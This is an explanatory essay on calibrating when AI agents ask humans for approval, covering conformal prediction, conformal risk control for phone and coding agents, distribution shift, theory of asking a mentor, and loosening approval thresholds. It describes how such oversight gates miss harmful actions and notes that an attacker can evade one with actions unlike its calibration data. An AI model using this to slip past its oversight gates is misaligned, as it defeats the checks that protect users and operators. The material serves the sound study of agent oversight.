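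Turan had a language model label 125 coding-agent actions in the roles of a "cautious", a "compliance" and a "pragmatic" reviewer. Agreement among the three, measured by a version of kappa for more than two reviewers, was 0.52. The cautious and compliance reviewers agreed fairly well (0.71), but the pragmatic reviewer agreed much less with either of them (0.42 and 0.47). They disagreed mainly about how much risk to accept.

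A model played these personas, so the result doesn't measure human disagreement. Real engineers know different things about a system and might disagree more. Turan also chose mostly hard cases, and people would presumably agree more often about ordinary ones.

Even so, the labels show how much a miss rate can depend on who defines danger. The pragmatic persona objected to 38 of the actions and the cautious one to 80. A trigger that flagged exactly the pragmatic persona's 38 would have a miss rate of zero by that persona's labels and at least 52.5% by the cautious one's, and collecting more cases wouldn't narrow that range.

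Before starting the audit, a company should name the person whose judgment counts for each kind of action. It can also have two people label each suspected miss independently. If they often disagree about the same kind of action, such as installing a new package, the company should clarify its policy on that action before trying to improve its estimate.

### Conformal prediction

A company can choose an error rate and use past cases to find the threshold that meets it, instead of choosing a threshold and then measuring its error rate. *Conformal prediction* does this, and it works even when the model's stated confidence is inaccurate. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) used it to decide when a robot should consult a person.

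In one example, someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, but there is a plastic bowl and a metal one. A language model lists up to four possible next steps, adds "an option not listed here", and gives its confidence in each. To set the threshold, the researchers collect 400 situations in which they know the right step and record the model's confidence in that step. If they want the right step to score at or above the threshold in at least 85% of new situations, they rank the 400 confidences from highest to lowest and use the 341st as the threshold.

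If that threshold is 0.3, the robot keeps every option with a confidence of at least 0.3. If its confidence is 0.48 for the plastic bowl and 0.41 for the metal one, it keeps both, so it asks. If the values are 0.85 and 0.09, it keeps only the plastic bowl, so it goes ahead.

This works because, if a new situation comes from the same source as the 400, the model's confidence in the right step is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it is among the top 341 is 341/401, or just over 85%. A worse model gets a lower threshold, so the robot keeps more options and asks for help more often. With GPT-3.5, which was biased towards certain answer letters, the robot asked for help in 86% of kitchen tasks instead of 67%, but it still met the 85% target.

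The robot can ask for help very often. In a multi-step sorting task with a 75% target, it asked at 58% of steps and at least once in 92% of trials. It completed 74% of the tasks, compared with 38% when it never asked. Ren and colleagues also assume that the person always answers correctly.

The guarantee applies to the average across all situations. If a tenth of situations are hard, a robot that is right in 90% of easy situations and 40% of hard ones meets an 85% target. If the hard situations are also the dangerous ones, the robot meets that target while getting 60% of the dangerous situations wrong.

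### Successors for software agents

Later systems apply the same idea to harm. *Conformal risk control* takes $n$ past actions with known labels and finds the loosest threshold for which

$$\frac{1 + \text{harmful actions that the threshold would have let through}}{n + 1} \le \alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is the harm the company will accept. Adding 1 to the count allows for the possibility that the next action is harmful. It also sets a floor, because no $\alpha$ below $1/(n+1)$ is achievable, however good the trigger is.

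*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to agents that operate a phone. One model scores the risk of each tap or swipe, and if the score is above the threshold, a second model decides whether to cancel the action, reconsider it or ask the user. The paper suggests an $\alpha$ of 0.01 to keep harmful actions to 1% on average. But that 1% is a share of all proposals, and in the running example only 0.2% of proposals are dangerous, so a trigger that never fired would meet the target. To limit misses to 10% of dangerous actions, $\alpha$ would have to be 0.0002. That takes at least 4,999 labelled actions, and with only that many, the threshold would have to catch all ten or so dangerous ones.

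Rahman and colleagues found a related problem within single actions. A payment, for example, has several fields, and a wrong account number does far more harm than a wrong note. Fields that specify a destination made up about 12% of all fields in their data, so a 1% limit on violations across all fields would permit violations in about 8% of destination fields. Rahman and colleagues instead set a separate threshold for each type of field. This worked for destinations, but for passwords and other credentials they had at most 22 examples to calibrate on, far too few to support a 1% limit.

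Counting harm per action can also hide how often a whole task goes wrong. If an agent does one harmful thing in 50 steps, only 2% of its actions are harmful, but the task still caused harm. Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues (2026) compared the two ways of counting in *G-CARB* by replaying recorded runs of two agents under attack. At three of the four settings they report, a gate calibrated on the per-step rate stayed within its limit but let harm through in 13% of one agent's runs and 23% of the other's, the same as with no gate. Gates calibrated on whole runs kept average harm below the limit, but at strict limits they stopped almost every run.

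Other results confirm that meeting the guarantee often requires a very large number of consultations. In *From Debate to Decision* (2026), several models deliberated and referred uncertain questions to a person, including 93.8% of the law questions. Better models can reduce the number of consultations. *CoFineLLM* (2025) trained a robot's planner to account for the conformal step. In a test with unfamiliar missions, the planner made about 49% fewer requests for help than one trained with an earlier method.

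### When conditions shift

The ranking argument fails if new situations differ from the calibration cases. The planner in *CoFineLLM* kept its success rate under the one shift tested, but that was luck, since the theory did not guarantee it. Rahaman, Deshmukh and Hota (2026) write in *When Environments Shift* that "these guarantees collapse" once the environment changes.

Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, tested thresholds on tasks such as extracting names from text and answering questions. When Kotte calibrated a threshold on one dataset and used it on a harder one, the error rate exceeded the target in 14 of 16 cases. A method that adjusts the threshold after each answer failed just as often. Kotte didn't test agents, but agents' conditions change at least as much, since users start new projects and companies replace the underlying model. An attacker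 can also cause such a change deliberately by looking for actions unlike anything in the calibration set.

If the company knows what has changed, it can correct for the change. Feng and colleagues propose giving more weight to calibration cases from apps that have become more common. This can't help with an app that wasn't in the calibration data. A company should at least recalibrate whenever it changes the agent's model, and send unfamiliar kinds of action to a person until it has labels for them.

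### A theory of asking to avoid catastrophe

Conformal methods start with labelled cases. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) asks what an agent can guarantee if it starts with none and even one catastrophic mistake is unacceptable. At each step the agent either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what they would do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, which the agent never observes. The goal is to keep the product of these probabilities close to the mentor's.

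The first result is that, in the worst case, an agent that asks at a shrinking share of its steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, each with its own safe action, so an answer in one section doesn't help in another. The agent never asks in most sections, so it has to guess there. Each wrong guess adds a little risk, and over a long enough run these risks make a catastrophe nearly certain.

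The agent can do much better if the mentor's decision rule belongs to a known family that is simple enough to learn from examples. Both results also assume *local generalization*, meaning that what the mentor did in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. The agent follows the rules that have best matched the mentor's answers, and asks whenever the situation is too far from any in which the mentor chose the action the agent is considering. It also asks at random, which can reveal mistakes in situations that look familiar.

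Under these assumptions, both the share of steps at which the agent asks and its extra risk of catastrophe over the whole run shrink towards zero as the run gets longer. If $T$ is the number of steps and $n$ is how many numbers it takes to describe a situation, then, leaving out constants and logarithms,

$$\text{questions} \sim T^{\frac{4n+1}{4n+2}}, \qquad \text{extra risk} \sim T^{-\frac{1}{2n+1}}$$

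With $n = 1$ and a million steps, the first formula gives a question rate of 10%. With $n = 10$ the rate is 72%, and the extra risk falls only by about half. Describing a coding agent's situation, which includes files, permissions and a conversation, would take far more than ten numbers. So although the theorem shows that an agent can become self-sufficient in principle, it doesn't give a company a useful limit on the number of consultations.

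*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that must also do useful work. It illustrates the need for a mentor with a problem called "Heaven or Hell", in which one of two untried actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Nothing distinguishes the actions in advance, so an agent with nobody to ask can't guarantee a good outcome.

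Local generalization can easily fail for software agents. If a mentor had approved the first two backup deletions in the earlier example, the agent would go ahead with the third unless its similarity measure accounted for how many copies were left.

The theory also assumes a mentor who answers every question and follows a fixed policy, so it doesn't cover a reviewer who gets tired. It guarantees only that the agent will be nearly as safe as the mentor. An agent that learned from reviewers who approve 86% of dangerous commands would come to run those commands without asking.

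### Loosening the threshold

Once a trigger has been running for a while, someone will propose asking less often because people approve nearly everything. Whether that is safe depends on how carefully people were reading the requests. If a reviewer catches a share $r$ of dangerous actions and approves $n$ requests of one type in a row, the $3/n$ rule gives an upper limit of about $3/(nr)$ on the share that are dangerous. After 500 approvals, the limit is 0.7% if the reviewer catches 90% of dangerous actions and 4.4% if the reviewer catches 13.6%. If the reviewer approves everything unread, the rule gives no limit.

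Under the cost rule, asking is worthwhile when $p \times L \times r > c$, where $p$ is the chance of a mistake, $L$ is its cost, $r$ is the reviewer's catch rate and $c$ is the cost of a question. After $n$ straight approvals, $p \times r$ is probably below $3/n$, so the company can stop asking after about $3L/c$ approvals. That is 15,000 if a mistake costs $10,000 and a question costs $2. This number doesn't depend on $r$, so a careless reviewer's approvals seem to justify stopping as well as a careful reviewer's do.

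After 15,000 approvals by the careful reviewer, the chance of danger is probably below 1 in 4,500, and the agent can go ahead alone. With the weak reviewer, the chance could still be as high as 1 in 680. The company has learned that this reviewer's answers aren't worth $2 each, but it hasn't learned that the actions are safe. It should replace the reviewer with a better check instead of removing the check.

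Claude Code is a large-scale example of such a change. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode is now the built-in starting mode for terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan. Anthropic's test with planted commands, in which the classifier did far better than the people it replaced, is much stronger evidence for this change than a high approval rate, which would have been a poor reason on its own.

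A company without a study of that size can loosen the threshold for one narrow type of action at a time, such as running one particular test script. It can then audit a large share of the newly unflagged actions, perhaps all of the first few hundred, and reduce the share as the audits keep finding no problems. It should decide beforehand which findings would lead it to restore the old threshold. For actions that could destroy the company's data, a single confirmed miss should be enough to restore it.
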